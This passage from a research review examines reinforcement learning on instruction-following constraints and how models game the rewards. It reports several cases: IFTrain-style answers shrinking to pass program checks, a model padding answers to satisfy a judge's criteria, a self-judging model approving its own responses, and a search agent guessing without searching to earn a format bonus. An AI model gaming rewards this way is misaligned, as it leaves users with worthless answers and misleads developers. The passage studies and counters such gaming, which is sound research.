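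Programs check the language and the word count, and an LLM judge checks the content. In tasks with an outline, reproducing the outline counts for 10% of the reward and the other constraints for 90%. A one-word answer would fail the content requirements and most of the outline, so it would receive very little reward.

With this training data, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of the high-scoring responses was under 30 words.

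Limiting the judge to one section also makes it more accurate. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 examples, using a score that averages performance on acceptable and unacceptable text, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.54 when given the whole document and 0.73 when given only the relevant part. Even then, it accepted 45 of the 78 examples that people had rejected. A judge this lenient may miss weak content, but it can still be strict enough that the agent gains nothing from one-word answers.

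The content requirements are the most likely reason for the difference, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. For example, a request for a document tends to lead to a long answer. The researchers therefore trained another model on LIFT tasks without outlines, in which every constraint applied to the whole response, as in IFTrain. Its answers didn't shrink either, which suggests that limiting constraints to sections isn't needed to prevent shrinking. The topics still differed, so a cleaner test would be to train on prompts that differ only in whether they include the content requirements.

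The IFTrain paper had already noted that models could game the program check, and it added a second score for general answer quality. Goldstein and colleagues describe only the program check in their run, so their result may not apply to the version with the second score.

After 180 steps, LIFT-Train had raised IFEval scores by 1.1 points and IFBench scores by 0.8, far less than IFTrain had. On AdvancedIF, which neither dataset imitates, LIFT-Train raised the score by 0.9 points and IFTrain lowered it by 1.8. These differences are too small to show much about general instruction following. The answer lengths and the examples are much stronger evidence of gaming.

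### Constraint training that left other abilities intact

Rewarding compliance with constraints does not always do damage. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judges the rest, including style and content. Each check passes a response only if it meets all the constraints assigned to that check. The reward is the average of the two verdicts, so a response that passes only one check earns 0.5.

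| Benchmark | Tulu 3 SFT before | After | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.4 | 12.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 36.4 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 54.8 |

Compliance rose by about 16 points in both models, while the other scores mostly stayed level or improved. Although the training contained only single-turn instructions, Tulu 3 SFT also improved at following system messages, and its SysBench score rose from 33.2 to 54.7.

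When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only the constraints that a program could check, Tulu 3 SFT scored 74.7 on IFEval. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, it scored 59.0, down from 63.0 before training. This is consistent with the IFTrain result, but about 78% of the training constraints needed the judge, so removing it took away most of the reward's coverage as well as its check on content.

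In *Soft-SVeRL*, the training that slightly improved mathematics scores also raised the IFEval score from 73.9 to 85.0 with the stronger judge. A reference run that used program checks for the reward raised IFEval to 88.9, and mathematics scores stayed within about one point of the starting model's.

That reference run makes it harder to explain why Wei and colleagues saw a sharp loss of mathematical ability after rewarding written constraints. They also used program checks, so the lack of a check on content cannot fully explain the loss.

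Where the model writes its reasoning may matter. Reasoning models separate their working from the final answer, so a constraint on the answer need not restrict the working. If a model writes both as one text, a short word limit or a required opening also affects how it solves problems. This could help explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the Amazon model kept their mathematical ability. It does not explain the result for Tulu 3 SFT, which is not a reasoning model and still improved in mathematics. (None of the papers tests this explanation.)

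Earlier training may also have helped. Wei and colleagues started from models without general instruction training, whereas the models in *VERIF*, *Soft-SVeRL* and *Rufus-Air* had all gone through supervised fine-tuning first, which may have made their way of solving problems harder to displace. Wei and colleagues did try 50 demonstrations, which only delayed the loss, but Chang and colleagues used nine million examples.

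Good mathematics scores do not rule out gaming, however. The mathematics problems have no added constraints, so a model could solve them normally and still give worthless answers to constrained prompts. A developer therefore has to test separately for loss of mathematical ability and for gaming of the kind seen with IFTrain.

During Chang and colleagues' instruction-following stage, the average response fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. About half of the prompts in that stage had only program-checked constraints. They see the shorter responses as a sign of more precise answers, and they report no serious gaming. The drop of one third is much smaller than the 84% drop with IFTrain. But the answers themselves still need checking, because a shorter answer could be either more concise or less complete.

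### Gaming a judge or a bonus

An LLM judge can check content, but a model can game it too. In one version of the reward, Chang and colleagues gave the judge about ten criteria per prompt for optional content. The model began writing long, repetitive answers that tried to meet as many of them as possible. The team solved this by including only criteria that a response must meet. For a user preference, this means the judge should score what the user asked for, not what the developer thinks the user might also like.

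A model that judges its own responses can raise its reward even more easily, by approving more of them without writing better ones. In *Soft-SVeRL*, one model wrote the responses and decided whether they passed, and training updated both abilities together. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 over 400 steps.

The researchers countered this by training the judge on labelled examples and recent responses, and by penalising it for approving responses that had failed the checklist. With these measures, the IFEval score reached 77.0 after 100 steps. With a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge, the score was still 73.8 after 200 steps, whereas a stronger separate judge had raised it to 84.0 by then.

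Peng and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same weakness when they replaced the program checks with their judge. The reward rose more than with program checks alone, but the trained model scored 81.7 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 when it was trained with both. They suggest that the judge may be easier to fit or game.

An agent can game even a simple format bonus. Chang and colleagues trained a model to search the web and at first gave it a bonus for putting its final answer in a box. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only if the agent had made at least two successful tool calls. An agent could still make two irrelevant calls and answer from memory, so they also inspected its sessions for this behavior.
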